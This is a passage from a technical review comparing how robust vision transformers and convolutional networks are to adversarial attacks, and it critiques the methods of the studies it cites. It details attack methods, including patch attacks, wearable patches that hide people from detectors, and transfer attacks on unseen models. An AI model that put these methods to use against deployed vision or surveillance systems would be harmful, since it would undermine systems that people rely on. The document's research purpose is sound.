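| ImageNet | ResNet-50 with GELU, 35.51% | DeiT-S, 35.50% | −0.01 | Bai and colleagues |
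| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-34-10, 49.3% | ViT-B/4, 49.2% | −0.1 | Shao and colleagues |
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt-B, 56.42% | ViT-B/16, 55.53% | −0.89 | Huang and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-70-16, 70.69% | ViT-B/2, 71.31% | +0.62 | Wu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-94-16, 73.71% | ViT-L/2, 74.97% | +1.26 | Bartoldson and colleagues; Wu and colleagues |

The gap between the transformer and the convolutional network is never larger than 1.3 points, and neither architecture is always ahead. The pairs are not perfectly matched. Shao and colleagues started their ViT-B/4 from weights pre-trained on ImageNet and trained every network for only 20 epochs, which they suspect was too short for the transformer.

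The last two rows are the basis for the claim by Wu and colleagues (AAAI 2025) that synthetic data lets transformers overtake convolutional networks. The pair with ViT-B/2 is their cleanest comparison, because both networks trained for 2,000 epochs with 50 million synthetic images. The transformer has a third of the parameters and needs 21.85 billion operations per image, compared with 38.81 billion for WideResNet-70-16. But the gap of 0.62 points is small, given that each figure has a standard error of about 0.45 points on 10,000 test images. There is also a stronger convolutional network to compare against. The smaller WideResNet that Bartoldson and colleagues trained with the same compute as WideResNet-70-16 is slightly ahead of ViT-B/2, at 71.59%, although the transformer needed less compute.

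Wu and colleagues say ViT-L/2 improves on the previous record by 3.9 points, but they compare it with a 71.07% network from 2023 rather than the WideResNet-94-16 from 2024. Most of the progress from ViT-B/2 came from longer training. ViT-L/2 reached 72.17% after 2,000 epochs and 74.97% after 10,000. The result shows that transformers can compete on small datasets, contrary to the old belief, but not that they are inherently better there, since the transformer needed a large synthetic dataset, a different optimiser and new settings to catch up.

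Leaderboard positions can give a very different impression. On RobustBench's April 2026 CIFAR-10 leaderboard, convolutional networks or systems built on them hold the first 43 places. The best transformer, XCiT-L12, is 44th with 57.58%, just below a PreActResNet-18, a much smaller convolutional network. But only three of the 99 entries are transformers, and all three come from one 2022 paper. If the organisers added the existing ViT-L/2 from Wu and colleagues and confirmed its score, the best transformer would move from 44th place to first.

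Transformers have the top results on ImageNet, although the 71.0% that Wang and colleagues reached with ViT-g/14 reflects scale more than architecture, because they did not train a convolutional network of that size on as many images. At smaller scales, modern convolutional networks keep up. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) compared ViTs with ConvNeXts and found that small changes mattered a lot, especially replacing the layer that cuts the image into patches with a short stack of convolutions. With that change, ConvNeXt was the most robust to ℓ∞ attacks, and the ViT generalised best to attacks under norms not used in training.

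### The claim that survives

Transformers are more robust than convolutional networks only in a narrow sense. Plain vision transformers with ordinary training tend to keep more accuracy than ordinary convolutional networks when each pixel changes by less than about 1/255. This lead shrinks when the networks are matched in size, and it does not extend to Swin. Changing the training can alter the lead by more than its original size. At the customary budget of 4/255, an attacker can reduce the accuracy of either type of network to about zero.

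For adversarially trained networks, the evidence doesn't support ranking either family as more robust. Transformers may have an advantage in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. ViT-L/2 is about two points ahead of WideResNet-94-16 on unaltered images, but Wu and colleagues set TRADES to put less weight on robustness than is usual for WideResNets, which tends to raise clean accuracy. In the comparison by Shao and colleagues, the ViT was ahead by 3.4 points at nearly equal robustness, but pre-training could explain that lead.

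## Which perturbations each architecture is weakest against

Two networks with the same robust accuracy can still fail on different perturbations. Adversarially trained transformers and convolutional networks have nearly the same robust accuracy under one kind of attack, which can change every pixel value slightly. Other attacks change only an image's broad structure, only its fine detail, or a few small squares by any amount. Under some of these, the two families differ by 15 points or more. A weakness caused by a layer type should reappear wherever a mixed network uses that layer, but a different training method could remove a weakness caused by training.

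### Coarse and fine detail

The Fourier transform expresses an image as a sum of waves. Low frequencies are broad changes in brightness, such as the fading of a sky, and high frequencies are fine detail, such as fur. Each wave has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its crests).

Convolutional networks are commonly thought to rely on fine texture and high frequencies, and transformers on lower frequencies. If so, ordinary gradient attacks, which mostly add fine noise, should be more effective against convolutional networks. *Disrupting Semantic and Abstract Features for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) cites earlier findings that high frequencies contribute substantially to convolutional networks' accuracy, and that normally trained networks are more sensitive to high-frequency perturbations.

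If the account is right, an attack that can work directly on low frequencies should expose the transformers. Kim and colleagues built one that can change the magnitudes M, the phases φ or the pixels of an image X:

X′ = 𝓕⁻¹{ M·δ_mag · exp( j(φ + δ_phase) ) } + δ_pixel

𝓕⁻¹ turns the waves back into an image, and j is the imaginary unit. The magnitude attack adjusts only δ_mag, the phase attack only δ_phase and the pixel attack only δ_pixel. Each one minimises

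λ·‖X′ − X‖₂ − CE(f(X′), y)

where CE is the cross-entropy loss. A larger λ gives a fainter perturbation. Kim and colleagues ran eight values of λ and compared the attacks at equal image quality, measured as peak signal-to-noise ratio, because a cap on pixel changes would mean little for a change of phase.

The pixel attack was the strongest against both ResNets, and the phase attack was the strongest against the ViTs and Swin-B. When perturbations were large enough to succeed often, the transformers matched or beat the ResNets under the pixel attack but did worse under the magnitude and phase attacks. Perturbations above 45 to 50 decibels are smaller, changing a typical value by about one level out of 255. At that size, the ViTs and DeiT-S were about as robust as the ResNets to magnitude and phase changes, and every transformer was more robust than the ResNets to the pixel attack.

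DeiT-S was an exception to the pattern, since the pixel attack worked best on it, as on a ResNet. The published model was trained partly to imitate a convolutional network's outputs, a method called distillation. The phase attack worked best on a DeiT-S trained without distillation. The two versions have essentially the same layers, so the difference came from training.

Another experiment combined the magnitudes of one image with the phases of another. ViT-B assigned the combined image to the phase image's class in 33.92% of cases, compared with 2.04% for ResNet-50. Both models almost never chose the magnitude image's class. ViT-B relies much more on phase, which carries the layout of a picture, but it had also trained on more images than ResNet-50. Kim and colleagues found similar attack rankings when they compared networks pre-trained on ImageNet alone, so the extra images are less likely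 to explain the rankings.

Against ResNet-50, a phase attack confined to the highest frequencies beat one that could use every frequency. Since the unconfined attack could have chosen the same perturbations, its optimiser must have missed some good ones. The gaps between attacks therefore partly reflect how well the optimiser searched on each network.

### How training moves the weak band

In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) computed ordinary adversarial examples, mostly with PGD at 8/255, then removed all frequencies above a cutoff and checked whether the attack still worked.

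Chen and colleagues filtered the high frequencies out of original and adversarial images, then gradually raised the cutoff. With only the lowest frequencies left, four undefended convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 were no less accurate on adversarial images than on the originals. As the cutoff rose, their accuracy on adversarial images climbed to around 40%, then fell to zero once the high frequencies returned. At low frequencies, ViT-B/16, Swin-B and DeiT-B were already 10 to 20 points less accurate on adversarial images than on the originals. Swin-B behaved like the other transformers in this test, although its accuracy under ordinary attacks is closer to that of convolutional networks.

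After adversarial training, however, ResNet-18 and WideResNet-28-10 also lost accuracy to the low and middle frequencies of adversarial images. Chen and colleagues confirmed this for ResNet-18 by swapping frequency bands between adversarial and original images. Convolutional networks are thus weak against high frequencies after ordinary training, and adversarial training shifts this weakness toward the band where undefended transformers are weak.

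Chen and colleagues suggest filtering out the middle and high frequencies to protect convolutional networks. But accuracy on the filtered images was only about 40% at best, even against an attacker who had not planned for the filter. An adaptive attacker would put the whole perturbation into the frequencies that the filter lets through. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) tested perturbations confined to one band, though on models that take both images and text. At 8/255, low-frequency PGD succeeded on 79% of 400 samples, and high-frequency PGD was also highly effective. So at the usual budgets, an undefended model can fail in several bands at once, and architectures differ mainly in which band is easiest to attack.

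### Texture and local shape

An older claim, related to the frequency account, is that convolutional networks recognise objects by texture, whereas people recognise them by shape. It is based on composite pictures, such as a boat's outline filled with the texture of a chair, which convolutional networks tend to label by texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object that these pictures spread the texture over the background too, so there is more of it to see. They instead removed one kind of information at a time, suppressing texture with a smoothing filter and destroying local shape by cutting the image into a 6 by 6 grid and shuffling the pieces.

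An older-style ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy without texture but only 28% without local shape. Without local shape, twenty human participants kept 76%, a ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62%, and ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional design, kept 65%. The 34-point difference between the two ResNet-50s comes from training. Some other convolutional networks, including EfficientNet and MobileNet variants, still depended heavily on local shape, so a newer recipe does not always help.

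None of these pictures was adversarial, and a network's reliance on a feature does not show how easily an attacker can exploit it. In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) compared 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in their training. They measured each network's bias toward shape and toward particular frequencies, and found that these biases could not reliably predict how well a network generalises, including how well it withstands adversarial attacks.

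### Patch-Fool

A patch attack changes only a small area of the image. In a ViT, an attacker who controls one 16 by 16 pixel square controls one token completely. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) designed *Patch-Fool* around this. The attack places no limit on how far each pixel may change, so the altered square looks like noise, but it covers only 1/196 of the image.

The attack first picks the square. For each token j in layer l, it adds up the attention that all tokens i pay to j, over all heads h:

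sⱼ⁽ˡ⁾ = Σₕ,ᵢ aⱼ⁽ˡ,ʰ,ⁱ⁾

The attack picks the token with the highest total attention in the fifth layer, because later layers mix the tokens too thoroughly to trace one back to a single square of the image. It then runs 250 optimisation steps on the pixels in that square to raise both the classification loss and the attention the square receives in every layer. Where the gradients of these two aims conflict, it removes the conflicting part of the attention gradient. On DeiT-B, the attention term strengthened the attack only with this correction. Robust accuracy was 22.12% without the term, 63.46% with the uncorrected term, and 18.95% with the corrected one.

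ResNets have no attention scores, so Fu and colleagues used gradient size to choose which square to alter in attacks on them. With one altered square and only the classification loss, robust accuracy was 6.25% for DeiT-S and 24.00% for ResNet-50. The larger models were almost equal, at 22.12% for DeiT-B and 22.64% for ResNet-152. Altering four squares reduced every network's robust accuracy to about 1% or less.

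The careful choice of square is not what makes transformers weak. When Fu and colleagues picked it at random, DeiT-S kept 7.41% and ResNet-50 kept 31.57%. The size of the change matters much more, as their results with a cap on each pixel in the square show:

| Largest change to one value, one square | DeiT-S robust accuracy | ResNet-50 robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 66.83% | 51.16% |
| 32/255 | 45.83% | 35.18% |
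| 128/255 | 14.50% | 24.64% |
| no cap | 6.25% | 24.00% |

DeiT-S is more robust than ResNet-50 until the changes become large, and the ranking also depends on how concentrated they are. When the attacker could change 0.4% of the pixels, about 200, by any amount, DeiT-S kept 16.63% accuracy and ResNet-50 26.52% if the changes all fell in one square. If they could be scattered across the image, DeiT-S kept 6.77% and ResNet-50 only 0.36%. Under Patch-Fool, ResNets are therefore more robust when the perturbation is dense and strong, and transformers when it is sparse or weak.

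Fu and colleagues used published networks, each trained with its own recipe, so their comparison alone cannot separate the effect of layer type from that of training. They also tested small networks after a low-compute form of adversarial training at 4/255. This training raised accuracy against one square from 4.01% to 22.48% for DeiT-Ti and from 12.66% to 23.48% for ResNet-18. With two squares, DeiT-Ti was still clearly behind, at 6.25% compared with 11.58% for ResNet-18.

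### The same attack under one recipe

In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) removed the difference in training by giving ResNet-50 exactly the settings used for DeiT-S. They then replaced whole squares on the transformer's token grid with optimised pixels. They also applied natural corruptions, such as noise and blur, to randomly chosen squares. The table gives the share of images each network misclassified, out of those both had initially classified correctly.

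| Altered squares | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 adversarial | 30.6% | 61.5% |
| 2 adversarial | 59.3% | 95.4% |
| 4 adversarial | 87.2% | 100% |
| 96 naturally corrupted | 18.2% | 7.4% |
| all 196 naturally corrupted | 49.8% | 38.9% |

The transformer is more robust than the convolutional network to corrupted image patches but much less robust to adversarial ones. Gu and colleagues trace both results to attention. A transformer can give a blurred patch little weight, but an attacker can design a patch to draw as much weight as possible. Attention weights come from a softmax, which exponentiates the scores. If 197 tokens have equal scores, each gets about 0.5% of the weight. Raising one token's score by 6 gives it 67%. Dividing all scores by 2 before the softmax, which Gu and colleagues call smoothed attention, would cut that to 9%. Smoothed attention made DeiT more robust to adversarial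 patches, with little loss of clean accuracy.

Comparisons with other designs support this explanation. Swin, which limits attention to local windows, was as robust to the patches as convolutional networks. Attacking one square fooled MLP-Mixer, which splits images into squares like a ViT but has no attention, on 31.36% of images, close to the figure for ResNet-50. The weakness therefore requires attention across the whole image, and splitting the image into squares is not enough to cause it. LeViT, which applies convolutions before attention, was between convolutional networks and ViTs in robustness.

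Patch attacks on the ResNets worked best at the centre of the image, even when Gu and colleagues selected pictures with the object in a corner. On DeiT, every position was about equally effective. A likely reason is that central pixels influence more of a convolutional network's units, whereas distance does not limit attention.

This is the strongest case in which a weakness follows from the layer type, but it has two limits. The first is that the attack depends on alignment with the model's grid. A patch computed for DeiT-S still fooled it on 8.43% of images after Gu and colleagues moved the patch by one grid square, but on only 0.27% after they moved it by one pixel. When the attacker optimised a patch at a random position, the rate fell from 61.5% to 47.9%, though DeiT-S still did worse than ResNet-50. *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* (2023) treats alignment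 as the main obstacle to physical attacks, where nobody can line up a sticker with a model's grid, and tries to remove that requirement.

The second limit is that the two studies' results conflict for faint patches. With one square and a cap of 8/255, Gu and colleagues fooled DeiT-Ti on 11.2% of images and ResNet-18 on 2.9%. Under the same cap, Patch-Fool made ResNet-18 misclassify about 37% of the images it had classified correctly, and DeiT-Ti about 20%. The studies used different training recipes and chose the square differently, and either difference could explain the reversed ranking. Both studies did find the transformer weak against a strong, aligned patch.

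### Texture patches

Bai and colleagues tested a different patch attack on the two networks they had trained to equal clean accuracy. The texture patch attack covers up to 10% of the image with four patches. It takes their patterns from a ready-made dictionary of textures and then optimises them. ResNet-50 kept 19.7% accuracy and DeiT-S kept 47.7%, so the transformer seemed more robust.

But only DeiT-S had trained with strong augmentation, which consisted of RandAugment (random distortions), MixUp (blends of two pictures) and CutMix (a rectangle from one picture pasted into another, with the labels mixed to match). Bai and colleagues then added these methods to ResNet-50's training:

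| Network | Augmentation in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under texture patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | none of the three | 76.9% | 19.7% |
| ResNet-50 | RandAugment | 77.5% | 24.3% |
| ResNet-50 | MixUp | 75.9% | 31.5% |
| ResNet-50 | CutMix | 77.2% | 49.1% |
| ResNet-50 | CutMix and RandAugment | 76.7% | 52.4% |
| ResNet-50 | all three | 76.4% | 48.6% |
| DeiT-S | all three | 76.8% | 47.7% |

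The original 28-point gap came from training, since the networks are less than one point apart when trained with the same three augmentations. CutMix accounts for most of the change, which makes sense because it trains the network on images that contain a piece of another image. The best ResNet-50 also stayed ahead of DeiT-S when the attacker had ten patches, with 34.5% against 28.9%.

This does not contradict Gu and colleagues, who trained their ResNet-50 with the DeiT recipe. A texture patch must resemble one of a set of textures and cannot take arbitrary pixel values, so it probably captures attention poorly. With matched training, the two families are equally robust to texture patches, but the transformer is less robust to freely optimised squares that exactly cover its tokens.

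### Patches for clothing

In *Vision Transformers*, Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025) tested patches meant for printing on clothes. They started from a method others had developed to hide people from convolutional object detectors. The method rotates, rescales and creases the patch during optimisation so that it still works when the cloth folds or the viewpoint changes. They fine-tuned four ViT-B/16 models to decide whether a picture shows a person, and the patches made the models miss the person in between 40.04% and 99.97% of the pictures of people.

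| How the ViT-B/16 was pre-trained | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| with labels, on ImageNet-21K | 40.04% |
| DINOv3, a newer method that learns without labels | 65.17% |
| with labels, on ImageNet | 66.40% |
| DINO, an earlier method that learns without labels | 99.97% |

Cools and colleagues conclude that patches transfer from convolutional networks to transformers, but they optimised the patches afresh against transformers, so their experiment supports only the narrower claim that the method works on transformers. They had no convolutional network for comparison and no plain or random patch of the same size. The patches covered 30% to 60% of the image at random positions, enough to hide much of a person without any adversarial effect. The success rate also counts people the model would have missed without the patch.

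All four models are ViT-B/16s, so the test cannot show whether transformers are weaker than convolutional networks against such patches. Their results differ by 60 points, however, which shows that pre-training matters. The researchers attribute the ImageNet-21K model's better result to its larger and more varied training set. This explanation is plausible but rests on one pair of models.

### Massive activations

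Massive activations are a few internal values, usually fewer than ten, that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Researchers first described them in language models. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports them in convolutional and fully connected networks too, and links them to robustness.

Their argument starts from the points at which ReLU units switch on or off. The distance from an internal vector x to a unit's switching point is

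|w·x + b| / ‖w‖

where w and b are the unit's weights and bias. With w = (0.6, 0.8), b = 0 and x = (1, −0.5), the distance is 0.2. Raising the first value of x to 100 makes the distance 59.6. One huge value can thus push x away from nearly every switching point, provided the units give that value enough weight. A small change to the image then switches few units, and the network behaves like a single linear function nearby.

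Fahradyan and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 and a small ViT on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training. In both, massive activations grew as the number of nearby switching points fell and accuracy under AutoAttack rose. The massive activations appeared early in the ViT, in the token the network uses for classification, but built up gradually across layers in the ResNet-18.

They then set the four largest values in the ViT to zero. The share of its predictions that stayed the same under attack fell from 39.84% to 21.88%, compared with 38.75% when they zeroed four random values. But zeroing the largest values also cut clean accuracy from 71.88% to 59.38%, so part of the loss may reflect general damage. Earlier work on language models, which they cite, found that replacing massive activations with their averages does almost no harm. Repeating the test with averages would separate general damage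 from a specific effect on robustness. They don't report this test for the ResNet-18.

The theory also does not limit the size of the slope, because distance from the switching points limits only how often the slope changes. A function that is linear around an image can still be steep, and Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to this kind of linearity. The proof covers only fully connected ReLU networks with residual connections, without attention or normalisation layers.

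Massive activations appear in both families, so they are a poor explanation for differences between architectures. Training and normalisation seem to matter more. Fahradyan and colleagues left batch normalisation, which standard ResNets include, out of their ResNet-18 because it prevents the late rise in robustness. The layer normalisation in the ViT did not prevent it. These image tests used a budget of 0.0025, about 0.6/255, so they do not establish robustness at 4/255 or 8/255.

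## Whether attacks transfer between architectures

Transfer between architectures matters most to an attacker who cannot see inside the target model and instead computes the perturbation on a surrogate. Convolutional networks and transformers have different weak points, and simple attacks computed on a convolutional network barely affect a vision transformer. Newer attacks often transfer, though most of them need more computation.

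### Why a perturbation works on a second network

The linear approximation behind FGSM also gives a rough account of transfer. Let s be the gradient of the loss on the surrogate and t the gradient on the target. The attacker adds ε·sign(s) to the image, and the target's loss rises by about

ε · Σᵢ tᵢ·sign(sᵢ)

The transferred attack's change to a pixel value raises the target's loss if the source and target gradients have the same sign there, and lowers it if they don't. If all entries of the target's gradient t have the same magnitude and a share p of the signs agree, the transferred attack has 2p − 1 times the effect of an FGSM attack computed on the target itself. With 55% agreement, it has 10% of that effect, which is about 39 times the typical effect of random noise on a 224 × 224 colour image.

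In the earlier linear example, FGSM at 4/255 shifted the score by 2.36. A transferred attack with 55% agreement would shift it by 0.24, which changes the odds between two classes by about a quarter. At 16/255 the shift is 0.94, and the odds change by a factor of 2.6. An attack can therefore succeed with weak agreement if the budget is large, which may be one reason transfer studies usually use 16/255.

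The gradient signs agree more often than chance because the networks learned the same task from the same data. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Commonality-Oriented Gradient Optimization* that transformers trained on one dataset rely on much the same low and middle frequencies, which carry shape. Their responses to high frequencies differ from model to model. So a network can be very sensitive to fine noise, but the noise that fools it may not fool another network.

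Attacks should transfer less well between the two families than within them, because a transformer's gradient tends to be discontinuous at patch edges, and because undefended transformers and convolutional networks are most vulnerable in different frequency bands.

### What happens when an attack takes more steps

Wang and colleagues ran more than a hundred published transfer attacks under one protocol. They used 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs, a budget of 16/255 and, for most attacks, ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Untargeted attacks took ten steps of 1.6/255. The targets were three other convolutional networks, four transformers and five defences. One of the transformers, Visformer, is a hybrid because it also contains convolutional layers.

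The plain iterative attack, which is PGD without the random start, made ResNet-50 misclassify 99.6% of the images. The same images fooled VGG-16 36.5% of the time and ViT 7.5% of the time. The single-step FGSM fooled ResNet-50 much less often (49.2%), but it fooled VGG-16 (54.6%) and ViT (11.9%) more often. Taking ten steps instead of one doubled the success rate on ResNet-50, the surrogate, and cut it by about a third on the other two networks. The later steps overfit to details of ResNet-50's loss that other networks do not share.

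### Keeping a perturbation from fitting one surrogate

A widely used remedy is momentum. Instead of following the latest gradient, the attacker keeps a running total g of all the gradients so far:

gₜ₊₁ = μ·gₜ + ∇L(xₜ, y) / ‖∇L(xₜ, y)‖₁
xₜ₊₁ = Proj( xₜ + α·sign(gₜ₊₁) )

Dividing by ‖∇L‖₁, the sum of the gradient's absolute values, gives each step a comparable weight in the total. The decay factor μ is usually 1. Suppose the scaled gradient for one pixel value over four steps is 3, −1, 2 and −1 in some small unit. The plain attack moves the value up, down, up and down, ending where it started. The running total stays positive, at 3, 2, 4 and 3, so the momentum attack moves the value up four times, a total of 6.4 levels at the benchmark's step size. Directions that persist over many steps are more likely to reflect something general about the image than a quirk of the surrogate at one point.

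**Averaging nearby gradients.** The Gradient Relevance Attack (GRA) corrects each gradient with the average gradient at several points around the current image. It also penalises pixels whose gradient keeps changing sign. Maximin Expected Flatness (MEF) looks for an image whose neighbours also have a high loss. The idea is that a second network's loss surface is a slightly distorted version of the first's, so a broad region of high loss is more likely than a narrow peak to still have a high loss on the second network.

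**Input transformations.** Other methods alter the image before each gradient computation. The Diverse Inputs Method (DIM) randomly resizes and pads the image, while others shift it, mix in a little of another picture, or cut it into blocks and shuffle them. A perturbation that still works after these changes cannot depend on exact alignment with the surrogate's filters. Altering the image has a similar effect to using a slightly different surrogate, without the need to train one.

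**Token and attention methods.** When the surrogate is a transformer, the attacker can change how the gradient flows back through it without changing the forward pass or the loss. Token gradient regularisation (TGR) removes the most extreme token gradients inside the attention and fully connected blocks and scales down the rest, because the extremes tend to reflect how one particular transformer routes information. Pay No Attention ignores the path through the attention weights in the backward pass, so the perturbation targets the content of the tokens rather than how this model weighs them against each other. Its companion, PatchOut, updates only a random selection of patches at each step so that the perturbation does not depend on all of them acting together.

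### Results from ResNet-50

The table gives the percentage of images that each network misclassified in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues. The last column shows results for a convolutional network with adversarial training. OPS is an input transformation method that also perturbs the image at random.

| Attack | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
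| One step (FGSM) | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 | 19.4 | 40.0 |
| Plain iterative | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 | 15.7 | 39.7 |
| Momentum | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 28.1 | 40.6 |
| DIM | 98.7 | 71.0 | 57.1 | 27.5 | 45.3 | 41.4 |
| GRA | 97.5 | 84.6 | 81.9 | 46.3 | 70.9 | 49.7 |
| MEF | 99.3 | 95.3 | 91.4 | 68.4 | 88.3 | 47.6 |
| OPS | 99.8 | 98.8 | 98.7 | 90.6 | 96.3 | 60.9 |
| Momentum, on all four convolutional networks | 99.4 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 32.2 | 65.3 | 43.4 |

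Adding three more convolutional networks to the surrogate raised success on ViT from 14.5% to 32.2%. GRA did better with ResNet-50 as its only surrogate, so how an attacker uses a surrogate can matter more than the number of surrogates. Researchers combine convolutional networks and transformers in a single defence partly because the simpler attacks have low success, but an attacker with OPS would fool this ViT on nine images out of ten.

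These comparisons don't hold compute equal, because many of the stronger methods compute gradients for several copies of the image at every step. Wang and colleagues ask researchers to report that extra computation. They also found that several methods did worse than older ones. One momentum variant from 2022 averaged 36.3% over all the models, compared with 52.7% for a 2021 method that should have been one of its baselines.

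Transfer also depends less clearly on architecture family than the ViT column suggests. The plain iterative attack from ResNet-50 fooled Inception-v3, a convolutional network, on 17.7% of images and Swin, a transformer, on 15.7%. The convolutional targets date from 2014 to 2018 and the transformers from 2020 and 2021, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of architecture from that of several years of progress in training. It includes no modern convolutional network such as ConvNeXt.

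Targeted attacks, which aim for a chosen wrong label, transfer much less. When Wang and colleagues ran the basic four-surrogate attack this way, its success rate on ViT was 0.0%. The best targeted success rate on ViT was 41.5%, from an attack that learns which combination of transformations to apply at each step.

### What the success rate hides

The plain iterative attack scored 39.7% on the adversarially trained network but only 7.5% on the undefended ViT. The gap arises because Wang and colleagues count the target's original errors as successes, so it doesn't show that the defended network is easier to fool.

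The benchmark results do not include the defended network's accuracy on unaltered images, but three pieces of evidence suggest that its ordinary error is close to 39%. First, the weakest untargeted attacks all score between 38.4% and 40% against it, however they work. Second, a different ResNet-50, adversarially trained at a budget of 2/255 in *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025), misclassifies 39.4% of unaltered ImageNet photographs. Third, targeted attacks almost never succeed, as expected if most untargeted successes are ordinary errors, which rarely land on the chosen label. In 24 of the 25 targeted results, the defended network gave the target label on at most 0.3% of images. The exception is OPS, at 45.2%, which is odd because OPS reached only 19.7% on the undefended VGG-16.

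If the ordinary error is 39% and those images stay misclassified under attack, the attack's real effect is its success rate on the other 61%.

| Attack from ResNet-50 | Reported success on the defended network | Success on images it classified correctly, assuming 39% ordinary error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain iterative | 39.7% | 1% |
| Momentum | 40.6% | 3% |
| MEF | 47.6% | 14% |
| GRA | 49.7% | 18% |
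| OPS | 60.9% | 36% |
| DRA | 70.8% | 52% |

The exact numbers depend on the ordinary error assumed. If it is 35%, the plain attack would reach 7% and GRA 23%. Under either assumption, GRA is at least three times as effective as the plain attack, although it looks only a quarter better in the reported figures.

The same inflation affects other columns. No attack from ResNet-50 scored below 7.5% on ViT, so much of the plain attack's 7.5% may be ordinary error too. The averages are worse, because nearly half of the plain attack's 27.7% average over all 13 models comes from ResNet-50 itself, which is not a case of transfer, and from two defences with high error rates. An evaluator can separate ordinary errors from the attack's effect by attacking only images that the target classifies correctly, or by reporting accuracy before and after the attack.

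In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) ran seven attacks at five budgets on medical images (skin, tissue, retina and chest X-ray). They tested transfer among four convolutional networks and among three transformers, but not between the two families. Transfer among transformers averaged between 91.1% and 93.4% for every pair. Transfer among convolutional networks ranged from about 72% when the target was ResNet-50 to 82% when it was Inception-v3. Curl and colleagues conclude that transformers share their weaknesses more than convolutional networks do.

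However, Curl and colleagues used networks trained on ImageNet's everyday categories and did not fine-tune them on the medical labels. A network that has never learned tissue types will misclassify most of the images even without an attack, and this seems to have happened here. All six single-surrogate attacks, which had no access to the target, succeeded on between 80.5% and 81.4% of images, although the same kinds of attack differ widely in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues. For the transformers, success had almost no correlation with the size of the perturbation (0.014), even though the largest budget was 16 times the smallest. Curl and colleagues take the weak correlation as a reason to report several measures alongside the success rate, but it is more simply explained by errors the networks would make without any attack.

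Their ensemble attack did better, at 92.3%. But it combined gradients from all the models in a family and was then tested on models in that family, so the perturbation apparently used gradients from the supposedly unseen target. The study therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the gap between families that Wang and colleagues found.

### Attacks designed to cross between families

Most token and attention methods start from a transformer. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, TGR on ViT fooled VGG-16 on 80.3% of images and ResNet-50 on 57.9%, and Pay No Attention with PatchOut reached 69.3% and 47.3%. The benchmark has no plain momentum attack on ViT to compare them with. Guesmi and Shafique (2025), in *TESSER*, provide one. They used 1,000 images that all their surrogates classified correctly, the same 16/255 budget and ten steps. Averaged over four undefended convolutional targets,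 the attacks from ViT-B/16 succeeded at these rates:

| Attack from ViT-B/16 | Average success on four convolutional networks |
|---|---|
| Momentum | 29.0% |
| Pay No Attention | 38.8% |
| TGR | 42.7% |
| Adaptive Token Tuning | 49.8% |
| TESSER | 58.8% |

TESSER combines three changes. It cuts the gradient through the attention blocks in the deeper layers, where attention is most specific to one model, and weakens the gradient elsewhere. It blurs the attacked image slightly at each step, which discourages fine noise. The blur reduced the high-frequency share of the perturbation's energy from between 53% and 56% under Adaptive Token Tuning to between 45% and 47%. The third change gives each token's gradient its own multiplier,

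multiplier = γ + λ·(1 − a)

where a is the size of the token's activation, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and γ is 0.5. Guesmi and Shafique describe this as favouring tokens with large activations, which they take to be the meaningful parts of the picture. As printed, the formula does the opposite if λ is positive, because the token with the largest activation gets the smallest multiplier. Without knowing which version they ran, one cannot credit the gain to attacking meaningful regions.

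TESSER's 74.4% success rate on convolutional networks is an average over four surrogates. The plain ViT-B/16 was the weakest, at 58.8%. PiT-B, a transformer that shrinks its grid of tokens in stages as convolutional networks do, reached 83.3%, and the hybrid Visformer-S reached 81.7%. Sharing some of the target's structure thus seems to help a surrogate, although these networks also differ in training. The paper reports a 10.9% gain over Adaptive Token Tuning, but the older method averages 67.6% in the paper's detailed results, which makes the gain 6.8 points.

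Gao and colleagues took a similar approach at the smaller budget of 8/255. They strengthened the low and middle frequencies of the image before computing the gradient, then weakened gradients that seemed specific to the surrogate. Their average gain over a method that works on high frequencies was 7.2 points on transformers but only 2.3 points on convolutional networks. This fits the idea that the frequencies transformers share are less important to convolutional networks, but the evidence for it is weak, because the gains over Adaptive Token Tuning were almost equal, at 10.1 and 10.5 points.

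A different approach is to learn from both families at once. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Danger Zone*, trained an image generator called JAD to do this. They computed adversarial examples on VGG-16 and on a ViT, and extracted from each network a map of the regions that influence its prediction. They added the two maps, giving more weight to the stronger one, and trained a diffusion model to concentrate its changes where the combined map is high. The generator works on a compressed code for the image, then decodes the result into pixels.

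With VGG-16 as the surrogate, JAD fooled three transformers on 76.3% to 88.8% of images, compared with 56.0% to 74.3% for the best rival. That is a large gain for transfer from a convolutional network to transformers, but there are several reasons to doubt it:

- JAD's generator learned from a ViT as well as VGG-16, whereas its rivals had only VGG-16. The comparison is not really between attacks with the same surrogate.
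- As Li and colleagues write the algorithm, the cap of 16/255 applies to the compressed code and not to the pixels. Decoding does not preserve such a cap, so JAD may have changed the pixels by more than its rivals could.
- With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, every one of JAD's scores is a multiple of 1/38. If that row comes from only 38 images, one image is worth 2.6 points.
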